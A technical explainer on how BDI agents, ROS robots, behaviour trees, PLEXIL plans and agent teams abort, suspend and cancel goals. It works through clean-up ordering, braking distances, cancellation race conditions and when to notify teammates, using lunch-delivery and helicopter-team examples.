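The assistant therefore sends two cancellations, first to the manager and then to the registry. Harland and colleagues built a prototype in about 1,100 lines of Prolog, and its trace of this case shows the two cancellations in the same order. They leave formal proofs to future work, so the evidence for the procedure is a few traces of one scenario.

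### How a goal ends in CAN

Thangarajah and colleagues define their procedure in CAN, an abstract language that captures the common features of several BDI platforms. A goal in CAN has three parts:

```
Goal(φs, P, φf)
```

The agent runs the program P until the success condition φs or the failure condition φf becomes true. If P ends before then, the agent runs it again. For the food order, φs might be "lunch for 20 is in the room" and φf "no caterer can deliver". Submitting the order form does not end this goal, because φs requires the lunch to be in the room.

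In the original language, the agent abandons P as soon as either condition holds, so any abort methods inside P would never run. Thangarajah and colleagues solve this by automatically translating each program into a longer one that keeps track of which plans are active and which ones the agent has decided to abort. For each plan v, the agent can then work out two things:

```
should abort v      =  abort(v), or abort(u) for some plan u above v
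should abort v now  =  should abort v, and nothing below v is active
```

When Alice withdraws, the first condition becomes true for the whole branch at once, but the second is true only at the bottom. When a plan's abort method finishes, the agent marks that plan as inactive, and the second condition can become true for the plan above. The agent can find the plans above v because v's identifier lists them, so the designer doesn't have to add "the lunch is off" to every subgoal's failure condition. In the later version by Harland and colleagues, the agent also pauses ordinary work throughout the branch as soon as it decides to abort, so it can't start new steps while waiting for clean-up further down.

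The 2007 translation also makes the agent abort one parallel branch when the other fails. For example, if a flaw in Alice's results ends the writing, clearance is pointless and the agent aborts it too. Harland and colleagues leave this case to future work in their combined system, because a goal may still be achievable after one plan for it fails. If one caterer can't deliver, another may, so the assistant shouldn't abort the name cards yet.

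Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, identify another fault in earlier versions of CAN. An agent could keep pursuing a goal it had already achieved or that had become impossible. They attribute this to an execution cycle that was too simple to keep the set of goals up to date. In their version, CANPLAN2, the agent ends each cycle by removing every goal whose success or failure condition has become true. They prove that an agent that starts without such goals has none after any later cycle.

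Sardina and Padgham also complain that CAN agents can keep pursuing a subgoal when there is another way to achieve its parent goal. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to buy a can of soda, but the shop has only bottled water left. An agent written in AgentSpeak, an older BDI language, might give up on quenching its thirst, while a CAN agent might wait indefinitely for more soda. A CANPLAN2 agent drops the subgoal of buying soda when it can't make progress on it and has a usable alternative, so it buys the water.

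Sardina and Padgham also prove that, apart from a special case for goals planned fully in advance, a CANPLAN2 agent drops a goal only if the goal's own success or failure condition holds, a goal above it has ended, or the agent has switched to another way of achieving a higher goal. A withdrawn parent fits the second reason if the designer has included withdrawal in the parent's failure condition. But CANPLAN2 agents discard the subgoals without clean-up, and Sardina and Padgham treat aborting as a separate problem.

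### When the clean-up goes wrong

Thangarajah and colleagues assume that an abort method always finishes, never fails and never has to be aborted. Otherwise an abort method might need an abort method of its own, and so on without end. They call the assumption pragmatic and acknowledge that abort methods can fail in reality.

Suppose the mail server is down when the assistant tries to withdraw Alice's clearance request. By default, the agent stops running the failed abort method, then cancels the paper number and drops the submission. The manager still has a request about a paper that nobody will submit, and the assistant no longer has a goal that would make it try again.

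The formal translation handles failed abort methods slightly better, because the agent then runs the plan's failure method. The submission plan's abort and failure methods both cancel the paper number, so the assistant would get a second attempt at cancelling it. The clearance plan's failure method is empty, so the request would stay open. SPARK, another BDI platform, lets the programmer specify what the agent should do after an abort method fails.

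An abort method that never finishes can do more damage than one that fails. If the clearance plan's abort method waits for the manager to acknowledge the withdrawal, and the manager is on leave, the clearance plan stays active. The assistant then never runs the submission plan's abort method, so the paper number also stays in the registry.

Alice might also change her mind during the clean-up. Suppose she finds a way to travel after the assistant has withdrawn the clearance request but before it has cancelled the paper number. In *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues make aborting a state that no command can interrupt. The assistant would therefore finish the cancellations, and Alice would have to start a new submission with a new number. This repeats some work, but stopping halfway would leave a valid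 paper number and no clearance request, a combination the original plan did not allow for.

A programmer can limit the damage by giving each abort method a deadline and turning whatever is unfinished by then into a new goal, such as "withdraw the clearance request". The agent can then finish the other clean-up, and retry the withdrawal later or ask Alice for help. The new goal has to sit outside the aborted branch, or the agent will drop it along with everything else there. Postponing a step works only if the remaining clean-up doesn't depend on it. For example, the assistant shouldn't close the lunch's budget code until it has paid the caterer's fee, however long that takes.

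### Suspending a goal instead

Aborting a goal is wasteful if the agent is likely to adopt it again. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) describes Alice, who wants both a laptop and a conference trip but can't afford both. Her assistant might abort the laptop purchase, but if it expects more funding soon, it should instead suspend the purchase and attach a reconsideration condition, such as an increase in funding.

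The agent first pauses everything in the branch, so that no step runs while it decides what to do. It then runs each plan's suspend method from the top down, the opposite of the order for aborting, because a suspend method can decide what happens to the work beneath it. The agent might abort a subtask that is easy to redo, let another finish because it is quick and uses no resources, and suspend the rest. If the organiser only postponed the lunch, the assistant could ask the caterer to hold the order and keep collecting replies from guests.

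Suspending a goal may require clean-up too. Harland and colleagues imagine that Alice's company allows clearance only for work in progress, so her assistant withdraws the clearance request when she puts the paper on hold and sends a new one when she returns to it.

*Operational Behaviour*, by Thangarajah and colleagues, describes a life cycle in which a goal is always in one of four states. It is *pending* before the agent decides to pursue it, *active* while the agent works on it and *suspended* while it is on hold. Only maintenance goals, such as keeping a battery charged, can be *waiting*. In this state, the agent monitors the battery and acts only when the charge is too low or the agent predicts that it soon will be. The agent can drop or abort a goal from any state. It can also suspend a goal before starting it, but that goal must return to pending before it can become active.

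When the reconsideration condition becomes true, the agent can resume the goal, keep it suspended, restart it from the beginning, abort it or drop it. In one example, a rescue robot called Alpha interrupts its search of a crash site to help another robot carry a survivor. When Alpha is free again, it has 30 minutes of battery life left and expects the trip back to its search area to take at least 15, so it recharges before resuming the search.

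The life cycle describes which state changes are possible, but not which are sensible. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* presents GROVE, a model that permits only some of the sequences the life cycle allows and specifies more precisely what counts as rational.

### What to check on resumption

The agent must first check whether anyone still wants the goal. Alice, for example, may now have the money for a laptop but no longer need one. The agent must then check whether its old plan still works. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, assign this check to the resume method, which either reactivates the suspended plans after checking them or drops them and restarts the goal.

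If the programmer hasn't written a resume method, the agent checks only the plan's in-conditions, the facts that must stay true while the plan runs. If one of them is false, the agent aborts the plan and looks for another. Aborting can be too drastic. In the 2008 paper, Alice's assistant suspends a task while entering her details on a website, and the web session expires. An active session is an in-condition, so by default the agent would abort the plan, find no alternative and fail the goal. A resume method that restarts the same plan avoids that failure.

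By default, the agent doesn't recheck preconditions, which only had to be true when it chose the plan. For the food order, one precondition might be that the caterer is free that day. If the lunch plan resumes with a new date, the assistant would carry on with a caterer who may be busy, unless the programmer has included this check in the resume method.

Mistakes in cancelling and cleaning up subgoals are easy to make, and the traces that Harland and colleagues publish contain some. According to their table of methods, the assistant should withdraw the clearance request when it suspends the submission, keep the paper number, and send a new request on resumption. In the trace, it also cancels the paper number, and on resumption it goes back to waiting for the manager's reply without sending a new request. The trace still ends with a submitted paper because the test input includes the manager's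 approval, although a real manager would have had no request to approve.

In another trace, Alice aborts the submission while it is suspended. The assistant withdraws the request and cancels the number, although it already did both when it suspended the goal. Repeating these two messages is probably harmless, but cancelling an order twice might incur two fees. An abort method should therefore check what is still outstanding before it acts.

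### What Jason provides

Jason is a Java-based platform for programming BDI agents in an extended version of AgentSpeak. Its library has separate actions for ending a goal and for putting it on hold:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `.drop_intention(g)` | Removes the intentions to achieve g |
| `.succeed_goal(g)` | Ends g as if the agent had achieved it |
| `.fail_goal(g)` | Ends g as if a plan for it had failed |
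| `.suspend(g)` | Stops all intentions for g until the agent resumes them |
| `.resume(g)` | Resumes a suspended g |

None of these is an abort in the sense used by Thangarajah and colleagues. The closest is `.fail_goal`, because Jason then generates the event `-!g`, and the programmer can write a clean-up plan that responds to it. But the same event follows an ordinary failure. If the assistant's usual response to a failed food order is to try again, cancelling the order with `.fail_goal` would make it place a new one. The programmer has to separate the two cases with a belief:

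```
-!order_food : lunch_cancelled      <- !cancel_order.
-!order_food : not lunch_cancelled  <- !order_food.
```

The assistant must add the belief `lunch_cancelled` before it calls `.fail_goal`, or the second rule will apply.

Harland and colleagues point out that the programmer also has to write and invoke the clean-up by hand. An agent in Jason can follow the children-first order, but the programmer has to build that order into the code for each goal. By their count, SPARK was the only one of six BDI platforms with dedicated abort methods, and none had dedicated methods for suspending or resuming. (They also say that programmers using Jadex, one of the six, can override a method that handles aborted plans.)

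When an agent resumes a goal, Jason produces an event that a plan can respond to, for example by sending the clearance request again. Checks on whether the goal is still wanted should come before the call to `.resume`, because the agent has already resumed the goal by the time the event appears.

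## Stopping a robot's action safely

Suppose a robot is carrying a tray of glasses to the meeting room when the organiser moves the lunch to a video call. In Harland and colleagues' abort procedure, the agent lets its current action finish before it cleans up. If that action is "drive to the meeting room", the robot will deliver the glasses anyway. But it can't stop abruptly either, because the glasses would slide off the tray. Once it has stopped, it still needs somewhere to put the tray down.

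Actions that involve contact are harder to end partway. If the robot is pouring water when the cancellation arrives, it has to turn the jug upright before stopping, because freezing the arm would leave the jug tilted and the water flowing. If it is pushing a plug into a socket, freezing the arm may leave it pressing on a half-inserted plug, so the robot has to ease off and then either pull the plug out or finish inserting it.

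### How far a robot travels after a cancellation

ROS, the Robot Operating System, is an open-source collection of software for building robots. One of its controllers moves the joints of an arm along a planned path. According to ROS's *Decelerate on cancel*, this controller by default responds to a cancellation by ordering every joint to hold its current position. At high speed, such an abrupt stop can trigger hardware faults or cause excessive wear. The designer can choose a gradual stop instead, in which the controller reads each joint's speed v and uses a set deceleration a to calculate

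```
braking time      t = v / a
braking distance  d = v · t / 2 = v² / 2a
```

The controller then slows all the joints so that they come to rest together, when the slowest one stops.

The same formulas apply to the braking of a robot on wheels, but the robot also keeps moving at full speed until the cancellation reaches its motors. Suppose it is moving at 1 m/s, the message takes 0.1 s to arrive, and the robot brakes at a gentle 0.5 m/s² to protect the glasses. It travels 0.1 m before it starts to brake and another 1.0 m during the 2 s it takes to stop, for a total of 1.1 m after the cancellation.

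| Speed | Travel during the delay | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.30 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 1.00 m | 1.10 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.20 m | 4.00 m | 4.20 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so at these speeds slowing down helps more than a faster message would.

Braking harder also shortens the stopping distance. Nav2, a navigation package for ROS 2, has a setting that makes a wheeled robot decelerate when its goal is cancelled. The setting is off by default, and when turned on it uses a rate of 3.2 m/s² unless changed. At that rate, the robot in the example would stop within about 0.26 m, but it would decelerate the glasses over six times as hard. Ideally, the robot would brake gently with a full tray and hard with an empty one. The arm controller can't do this because the designer has to fix its deceleration before it starts running,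 so the value has to suit the most delicate load.

Learned policies can add further delay. Many of them output a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, each time they run. If a robot moving at 1 m/s finishes a one-second chunk before it responds to a cancellation, it can travel up to a metre further, for a total of 2.1 m. The robot should discard the rest of the chunk and hand over to an ordinary braking routine. That routine stops the robot's motion but doesn't set a tilted jug upright, and a policy trained only on complete pours may not be able to end one halfway.

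### Choosing where to stop

Stopping as soon as possible can leave a robot in a bad place, such as a doorway. Suppose the robot blocks the doorway if its centre comes to rest anywhere in a 0.8 m stretch, and it needs 1.1 m to stop. If the cancellation arrives when its centre is between 0.3 m and 1.1 m short of that stretch, braking immediately will leave it blocking the doorway. It should instead keep its speed until its centre reaches the stretch and then brake, which brings it to rest 0.3 m beyond the far end.

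This affects when the robot has to check its parent goal. The assistant could make its last check just before submitting the caterer's order, but the robot has to make its last check at least 1.1 m before the doorway, because after that it can't stop before entering. If it slows to 0.5 m/s on the approach, it can make the check as late as 0.3 m away.

Designers can treat pouring from a jug like the doorway, as a stretch in which the robot has to continue until it reaches a safe state. They should keep such stretches short and put a check before each one. Emergencies need a separate rule. The robot can take an extra second to stop somewhere sensible if nobody wants the glasses any more, but if a person steps in front of it, it should brake as hard as it can, even if that breaks the glasses.

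### Cancelling an action in ROS 2

In ROS 2, a long-running task such as driving to a room is called an action. One program, the client, sends a goal to another, the server, which controls the robot. ROS's *GoalStatus* defines six states for a goal that the server has accepted:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ACCEPTED | The goal is waiting to start |
| EXECUTING | The server is carrying out the goal |
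| CANCELING | A client has asked the server to cancel the goal, and the server has agreed |
| SUCCEEDED | The server achieved the goal |
| CANCELED | The goal ended because a client asked for this |
| ABORTED | The server ended the goal without such a request |

ABORTED therefore usually means that the goal failed, whereas a goal that the agent has abandoned should end as CANCELED.

The server can accept or reject a cancel request. If it accepts, the goal enters CANCELING, and the robot in the example then takes about two seconds to stop. An early draft let a goal go directly from EXECUTING to CANCELED. In the discussion opened by sloretz (2018), the developers removed that transition so that ROS handles the accepted request and the server's own code confirms when the goal has ended. A client should wait for CANCELED before sending the robot elsewhere, because the robot may still be moving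 after the server accepts the request.

After the server accepts a cancellation, the code that drives the robot has to check for the CANCELING state, bring the robot to a stop and do any clean-up. If that code never checks the goal's state, the robot will carry on to the meeting room. Programmers can easily miss this. One asked on a ROS forum, in *What does "ACCEPTED" and "CANCELING" states do in the action state machine?*, where the clean-up function was supposed to go.

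ROS's *CancelGoal* lists three reasons why a cancel request may have no effect: the server rejected it, no goal has the given ID, or the goal has already ended. A server might reject a request because the robot is in a doorway, but the client would have to resend it later. It is usually better for the server to accept the request and keep the goal in CANCELING until the robot reaches a safe place.

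If the robot delivers the glasses while the cancel request is still in transit, the client receives the third answer and the goal remains SUCCEEDED. That answer doesn't show how the goal ended, so the client has to look up the result. The robot may still have the tray if the delivery failed, but if it succeeded, the glasses are on a table in an empty room and the agent needs a new goal to fetch them. A goal can also succeed after the server has accepted the cancel request, if the robot finishes before it can stop.

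A request can cover several goals, depending on whether the client fills in a goal ID, a time or both:

| Goal ID | Time | Goals to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | All of them |
| Given | Empty | The one with that ID |
| Empty | Given | All those accepted at or before that time |
| Given | Given | The one with that ID and all those accepted at or before that time |

The third row is useful when a parent goal changes, because the agent can cancel everything the server accepted under the old plan without affecting goals it sends later. The first and last rows are easy to misuse. A request left blank by mistake cancels every goal on the server, and adding a time to a request for one goal makes it cancel more goals, not fewer.

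### When a new goal replaces the old one

ROS 1, the older version, provides a ready-made server with a simpler rule. According to ROS's documentation, this server has only one active goal at a time, and a later goal preempts an earlier one. So an agent that sends "take the tray back to the kitchen" doesn't have to cancel the delivery first. But if the organiser withdraws the lunch and the robot has no new goal, the agent still has to cancel the delivery explicitly.

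The rule also lets unrelated tasks interrupt each other. If a second program asks the robot to fetch a parcel, the robot gives up the delivery even though the lunch is still on. The server orders goals by their timestamps, so a new goal from a computer whose clock runs slow may count as the older one. The matching client stops listening for updates on the old goal as soon as it sends a new one, so the agent may never learn where the tray ended up. The ROS Wiki warns that even a client that tracks the goal's state may miss some of the server's updates.

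In ROS 2, each server has its own policy for handling a new goal while another is running. In ROS's *Understanding actions*, a simulated turtle's server ends the first goal when it receives a second. Another server might refuse the second goal or finish the first before starting it. Finishing the first would be the worst choice here, because the robot would deliver the glasses before bringing them back. An agent that doesn't know the server's policy should cancel the old goal, wait for it to end and then send the new one.

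### Halting a branch of a behaviour tree

Many robots choose among their actions with a behaviour tree. Several times a second, the program *ticks* the root, which passes the tick down to some of its children. ROS's *Terminology* compares a tick to a single function call. Each node that receives a tick returns SUCCESS, FAILURE or, if its work will take longer, RUNNING. A tree for the glasses might look like this:

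```
ReactiveFallback
    ReactiveSequence
        Is the lunch still in person?
        Carry the tray to the meeting room
    Take the tray back to the kitchen
```

A sequence runs its children in order and stops at the first failure. A fallback tries its children in order until one succeeds. The reactive versions start again from their first child on every tick. When the meeting moves to video, the tree responds as follows:

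1. On the next tick, the question about the lunch returns FAILURE.
2. The sequence no longer selects "carry the tray", which is still RUNNING, so it calls that node's `halt()` function.
3. The sequence returns FAILURE to the fallback.
4. The fallback ticks "take the tray back".

An ordinary sequence would go straight back to the running child on each tick without rechecking the lunch condition, so the robot would still deliver the glasses. The designer therefore has to put the condition that justifies an action under a reactive parent.

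Even then, the child has to be written so that it can be halted. BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used library, has a type of action that can't return RUNNING, as its ROS documentation explains. If a programmer writes "carry the tray" as one of these, the tick doesn't return until the robot has arrived, and until then the tree can't check on the lunch or call `halt()`. A tutorial for the library, *Concurrency and Asynchronous Nodes*, recommends splitting the work into a function that starts it, one that briefly checks on it at each tick and one that cleans up after a halt.

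Another type of action runs in a separate thread, so the tree can keep ticking. The programmer still has to write the `halt()` function in ROS and make the code in the thread respond to it. If that code never checks whether it should stop, the tree moves on to "take the tray back" while the old thread still drives the robot towards the meeting room. The same happens if `halt()` updates the tree but doesn't send a cancel request to the server that controls the wheels.

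It is also unclear how long `halt()` should take. If it waits for the robot to come to rest, the whole tree freezes for about two seconds, including any branch that detects people. If it returns immediately, the next action may start while the robot is still moving. A designer can avoid both problems by making braking its own action, which returns `RUNNING` until the robot stops, and by leaving collision avoidance to a separate program.

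A halted behaviour tree node doesn't report how far it got. In *Handle a halted node differently than a preempted node*, a BehaviorTree.CPP user pointed out that SMACH, a library for building robots from state machines, has a separate outcome, PREEMPTED, for interrupted actions. In a behaviour tree, an action that fetches a tray has to record elsewhere whether the robot has already picked it up. Otherwise, the robot may try to take back a tray it isn't holding.

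### Ending everything beneath a PLEXIL node

NASA developed the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) to support autonomous spacecraft operations, according to NASA's *Formal Semantics of PLEXIL*. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes, and each node can have conditions that end it early. According to the language's manual, PLEXIL (2021), a node's outcome is Failure if its *invariant condition* becomes false while the node is running, and Interrupted if its *exit condition* becomes true. The PLEXIL overview recommends the exit condition for cancelling a plan deliberately. The language therefore distinguishes failure from abandonment, which many BDI platforms leave to the programmer.

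Both conditions also end every node below. A plan for the glasses could have this structure:

```
Lunch service
    Serve glasses             exit when the lunch is not in person
        Drive to the room
        Put the tray on the table
    Return the tray           start when "Serve glasses" has ended as Interrupted
```

When the meeting moves to video, the exit condition of "serve glasses" becomes true. "Drive to the room" depends on its ancestors' conditions as well as its own, so it aborts its command to the wheels. As PLEXIL's *Node State Diagrams* (2025) describes, it then waits for the abort to complete. "Serve glasses" waits until none of its children is running, and then "return the tray" can start. This order protects the glasses only if the wheel-control software waits until the robot has stopped before reporting the abort as complete. If it reports completion as soon as it receives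 the abort command, the robot may set off for the kitchen while it's still braking.

An interrupted node aborts its children without clean-up, so a clean-up step inside "serve glasses" would never run. "Return the tray" therefore has to be a sibling of "serve glasses". A BDI abort method, by contrast, is part of the plan it cleans up after.

A gentler option is the *end condition*. When it becomes true, running children finish normally and waiting children don't start. This suits a node that pours water, because the robot finishes filling the current glass and doesn't start another. It is a poor fit for a long drive, because the robot would complete the trip before stopping.

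Some details of the language could leave a stale action running:

- PLEXIL conditions can be true, false or unknown. An exit condition has to become true and an invariant has to become false, so neither ends the node if the robot loses its connection and no longer knows whether the lunch is on.
- The plan can read a fact in a way that wakes the program whenever the fact changes, or in a way that doesn't. With the second, the robot may not notice the cancellation until some other event wakes the program.
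- PLEXIL 4 checks the exit condition of a node that is waiting to start, but PLEXIL 6 doesn't. In PLEXIL 6, the programmer should use a *skip condition* to remove a node that hasn't started yet.

### Faults in real robot software

Timing causes many of the documented faults. For example, a behaviour tree may halt an action just after sending its goal to a ROS 2 server. Until the server replies, the client has no *goal handle*, the reference it needs to cancel the goal. *Fix cancel goal with empty goal handle* (vicmassy, 2024), merged in April 2024, added a check that protects the halt function when the handle is missing.

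Ten days later, the user robin-mueller objected that the fix hid the problem. Before the fix, the halt threw an error, which this user's program caught so that it could try again once the goal arrived. With the fix, the program could no longer detect that the cancellation had failed. The server could then accept a goal the tree had already abandoned and start moving the robot.

The discussion produced three possible fixes. The tree could wait for the server's reply when it starts the action, wait for the reply during the halt, or report an error. The library's maintainer wanted every goal to be cleaned up, even if the halt had to wait, and didn't want the halt to throw errors. robin-mueller preferred waiting at the start, because the node would then return RUNNING only once the server had accepted the goal, and the tree could try something else if the server didn't reply in time.

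The opposite case, where the goal ends too early, also caused a fault. If the server finishes before the tree sends its cancel request, the client has already deleted the goal's handle, so the request throws an error. The error passes up through the halt function and makes the program running the tree report its own goal as ABORTED instead of CANCELED. A higher level that retries failed goals could then restart the unwanted delivery. *fix(RosActionNode): swallow UnknownGoalHandleError in cancelGoal* (falfab, 2026) is a patch that catches this one error and treats the goal as finished. It includes a test that recreates the timing.

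falfab calls the early finish harmless because the goal has ended, which is what the halt was trying to achieve. That is true of the motion, but if the goal ended in success, the glasses are in the meeting room and somebody has to collect them. The patch also leaves the case of the missing handle as it was, so that gap was still open two years after robin-mueller described it.

ROS's *Changelog for package mbf_abstract_nav* lists fixes for more faults of both kinds in Move Base Flex, a ROS navigation package. In 2019, its developers stopped the package from losing goals during replanning. In 2020, they made the cancellation of a controller wait until its control loop had stopped, and added a command that sets the robot's speed to zero on cancellation. In 2021, they dealt with cancel calls that the software could miss. They also stopped it from resetting the flag that marks a goal as cancelled,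 because a reset undid any cancellation still in progress.

ROS 2's own action library had similar faults. ROS's *Changelog for package rclcpp_action* records that, since May 2021, the server has rejected a cancel request if the goal can't enter CANCELING. Before that, the server could apparently accept a cancel request even though the goal carried on. The same release fixed a deadlock in the code that handles cancel requests, and a July 2021 release fixed a timing error that occasionally lost a goal's result. In an April 2026 release, the developers restricted progress reports to goals in the EXECUTING state. To track a robot while it brakes, a client therefore has to get the robot's position and speed from another source.

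These records don't show how often the faults occurred, but they suggest testing cancellations sent before the server has accepted the goal, during the movement, just as the goal ends, and while an earlier cancellation is still in progress. Each test should measure the wheels' speed as well as the reported state, because a goal can be marked CANCELED while the robot is still moving.

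## Informing other agents that a shared goal has been dropped

Suppose the caterer uses a software agent to schedule its kitchen, and this agent has accepted the assistant's order. If the meeting moves to video and the assistant tells nobody, the kitchen still cooks for 20. Likewise, if the caterer's van breaks down and its agent drops the order without telling the assistant, the assistant keeps waiting for a lunch that isn't coming.

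### Joint persistent goals

Levesque and colleagues illustrate the problem with two drivers in a convoy, where A leads the way until B knows how to get home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A then realises that they don't know where B lives, A has to give up the goal as impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off without telling B. Because either driver could leave without explanation, A can also misread B's actions. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

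To rule this out, Levesque and colleagues define a joint persistent goal, a version for two agents of the relativised goal that names its reason:

```
JPG(x, y, p, q) ≡ MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p)
    ∧ UNTIL( MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q), WMG(x, y, p) )
```

MB stands for mutual belief: x and y both believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. MG means that they mutually believe that both want p. WMG means that they mutually believe that each has p as at least a weak goal, which for x is

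```
WG(x, y, p) ≡ [ ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ]
    ∨ [ BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p)) ]
    ∨ [ BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p)) ]
```

In words, x either still wants p, or believes that p is true or impossible and wants y to know it too. The definition uses this weaker kind of goal because agents learn things separately. An agent that privately discovers p is impossible can't go on wanting it, but its partner doesn't yet know it's impossible. Levesque and colleagues prove that the agent's commitment to p then becomes a commitment to establishing mutual belief that p is impossible.

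For the lunch, p is "lunch for 20 is in the room" and q is "the organiser wants an in-person lunch". If the van breaks down and no other transport is available, the caterer's agent believes that p is impossible and has to tell the assistant. The move to video, however, makes q false while p remains possible. The assistant's belief matches neither of the last two lines of the weak goal, so it has to keep wanting the lunch until both agents believe that q is false, but the definition doesn't require it to tell the caterer.

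Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, add the missing line:

```
    ∨ [ BEL(x, ¬q) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, ¬q)) ]
```

The assistant can now drop the goal of getting lunch as soon as it hears from the organiser, provided that it adopts the goal of informing the caterer. In their account, an agent that accepts a request makes its commitment depend on the requester remaining committed, so the caterer's agent can also drop the order when the assistant announces that it has withdrawn. Once the caterer's agent acknowledges the announcement, the assistant knows that it has nothing more to do.

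Until the caterer's agent hears this, it should keep cooking, even if it suspects that the lunch is off. Levesque and colleagues argue that it should persist because its partner has committed to speaking up if the work becomes futile, and because a team whose members quit at the first doubt would fall apart. The caterer's agent therefore doesn't have to keep asking whether the lunch is still on, but it depends on the assistant to send the message promptly.

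### What went wrong with the helicopters

Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, describes what happened to a team of agents without such a rule. The agents flew up to eight attack helicopters in a military training simulator, and their programmers had written a separate coordination plan for each situation they foresaw. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, the team failed in ways nobody had foreseen:

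- The commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but didn't tell the others, who planned a detour around it.

Tambe's remedy was STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork based on joint persistent goals. Each agent keeps its private beliefs separate from its copy of the "team state", which holds what it takes the whole team to believe. It can end a team activity only by changing the team state:

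1. The designer lists the conditions that make the activity achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.
2. An agent notices that one of its private beliefs meets such a condition and that this belief is missing from the team state.
3. It broadcasts the belief to the agents that share the activity, which may be only a subteam.
4. The agents update their team states and end the activity.

The message also includes whatever the team needs for its next activity. A pilot that spots tanks on the route tells the others to abandon the flight plan and gives the tanks' position and direction so that everyone can evade them. Similarly, if a colleague was going to set up the meeting room, the assistant should send them the video link with the cancellation.

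A crashed scout can't broadcast anything, so STEAM also records which roles an activity depends on. For example, waiting for a scouting report requires a scout, so when the other pilots see that the scout is gone, they conclude that the activity is unachievable and look for a replacement. If they find none, they return to base.

### When a message is worth sending

According to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), an earlier system by Jennings had agents announce that they had achieved a joint goal as soon as they believed it. STEAM is more selective, because radio messages take time and can reveal a team's position to an enemy. An agent sends a message only if

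```
τ · Cmt > Cc
```

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, Cmt is the harm if they act on the old goal, and Cc is the cost of the message. In good visibility, pilots don't announce that they have reached a waypoint, since everyone can see it and a misunderstanding would do little harm. They do announce enemy tanks, because even a small chance that a teammate has missed them is too dangerous.

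Suppose a message costs the assistant the equivalent of £1. If there is a 90% chance that the caterer hasn't heard about the move to video, and an uncancelled order would waste £80, silence costs £72 on average, so the assistant should write. A colleague whom the organiser copied into the announcement almost certainly knows. If the chance that they don't is 1% and the possible loss is £50, silence costs 50p on average, so a message isn't worth sending.

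The agent may also be unsure whether the goal has gone. If δ is the probability that it has, and Cn is the cost of a false alarm, the rule becomes

```
δ · τ · Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) · Cn
```

If a false cancellation would cost the caterer £60, the assistant should announce that the lunch is off only when it is at least 46% sure. If it is less sure, it can use a milder STEAM message, which warns of a threat to the goal without ending it. The caterer could then put off buying fresh food.

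Tambe compared three teams that used the same costs. "Balanced" agents followed the rule, "cautious" agents always communicated, and "reckless" agents communicated only when the possible harm from not doing so was high. With four helicopters, the balanced team completed its attack mission under all six sets of conditions tested, which varied in visibility, message cost and other factors. The cautious team did too, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even in normal conditions, because no agent sent a message if leaving it out would do only moderate harm.

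In a second task, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team succeeded with just one or two messages, so the balanced team had sent more than it needed to. But of the two, only the balanced team coped when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

The cautious team was too slow to run in real time with more than six agents in the attack task or seven in the escort task, though all the agents shared one workstation. The message counts include messages that start team activities, so they don't show how many cancellation messages the rule avoids.

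The rule can fail when an agent misjudges τ. An agent that decides not to send a message still updates its own copy of the team state, as if everyone knew. If its teammates don't know, it moves on while they continue with the old goal, and it has no remaining reason to tell them. STEAM also rates each quantity only as low, medium or high, and the designer has to supply the costs.

### Whether a change of goal releases the agent

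Smith and Cohen's rules make it easy for an agent to get out of a promise. If the caterer's agent receives a bigger order for the same day, it can announce that it will never deliver the assistant's lunch, and the joint goal ends. Smith and Cohen would prefer to say that the agent has violated the joint goal, but under their theory, one can only conclude that the joint goal never existed.

Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, argue that an agent shouldn't be free to abandon its partners just because it has found something slightly better to do. It also can't promise an outcome with certainty, since its actions may fail. They propose that an agent commit to acting in a way that, judged from the moment of the promise, would bring about the outcome with at least the promised probability. If it later learns that its rewards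 differ from what it expected, it may switch only to a plan that would have kept the promise from the start and that fits the actions it has already taken.

In their example, a robot can open a gate for a human user, who gains 3 units if the gate is open. There is a 50% chance of a crowd at the switch, which would make going there costly for the robot. The robot finds out after its first step whether the crowd is there.

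| Robot's policy | Robot's reward, no crowd | Robot's reward, crowd | Average for robot | Average with user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the gate | 1.01 | −5.01 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| Open it only if there is no crowd | 1.01 | −0.81 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Never open it | −0.79 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

(Durfee and Singh give the first average as −3, but their figures for the two cases average −2. The last column assumes that a half chance of an open gate is worth half as much to the user.)

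A robot that has promised with certainty to open the gate must do so even when it finds a crowd and loses 5.01. If it instead promises to open the gate with a probability of 0.5, it can turn back when there is a crowd without breaking its promise. This is better for the robot and user together, and the user knows to plan another route.

By this standard, an unconditional promise to the caterer would oblige the assistant to go ahead with the lunch even after the organiser cancelled it. An assistant acting for someone else shouldn't make such a promise, because it can't guarantee that person's goal. It should agree on cancellation terms when it places the order. If one in ten of the organiser's lunches moves to video, the assistant can tell the caterer, who can plan for that.

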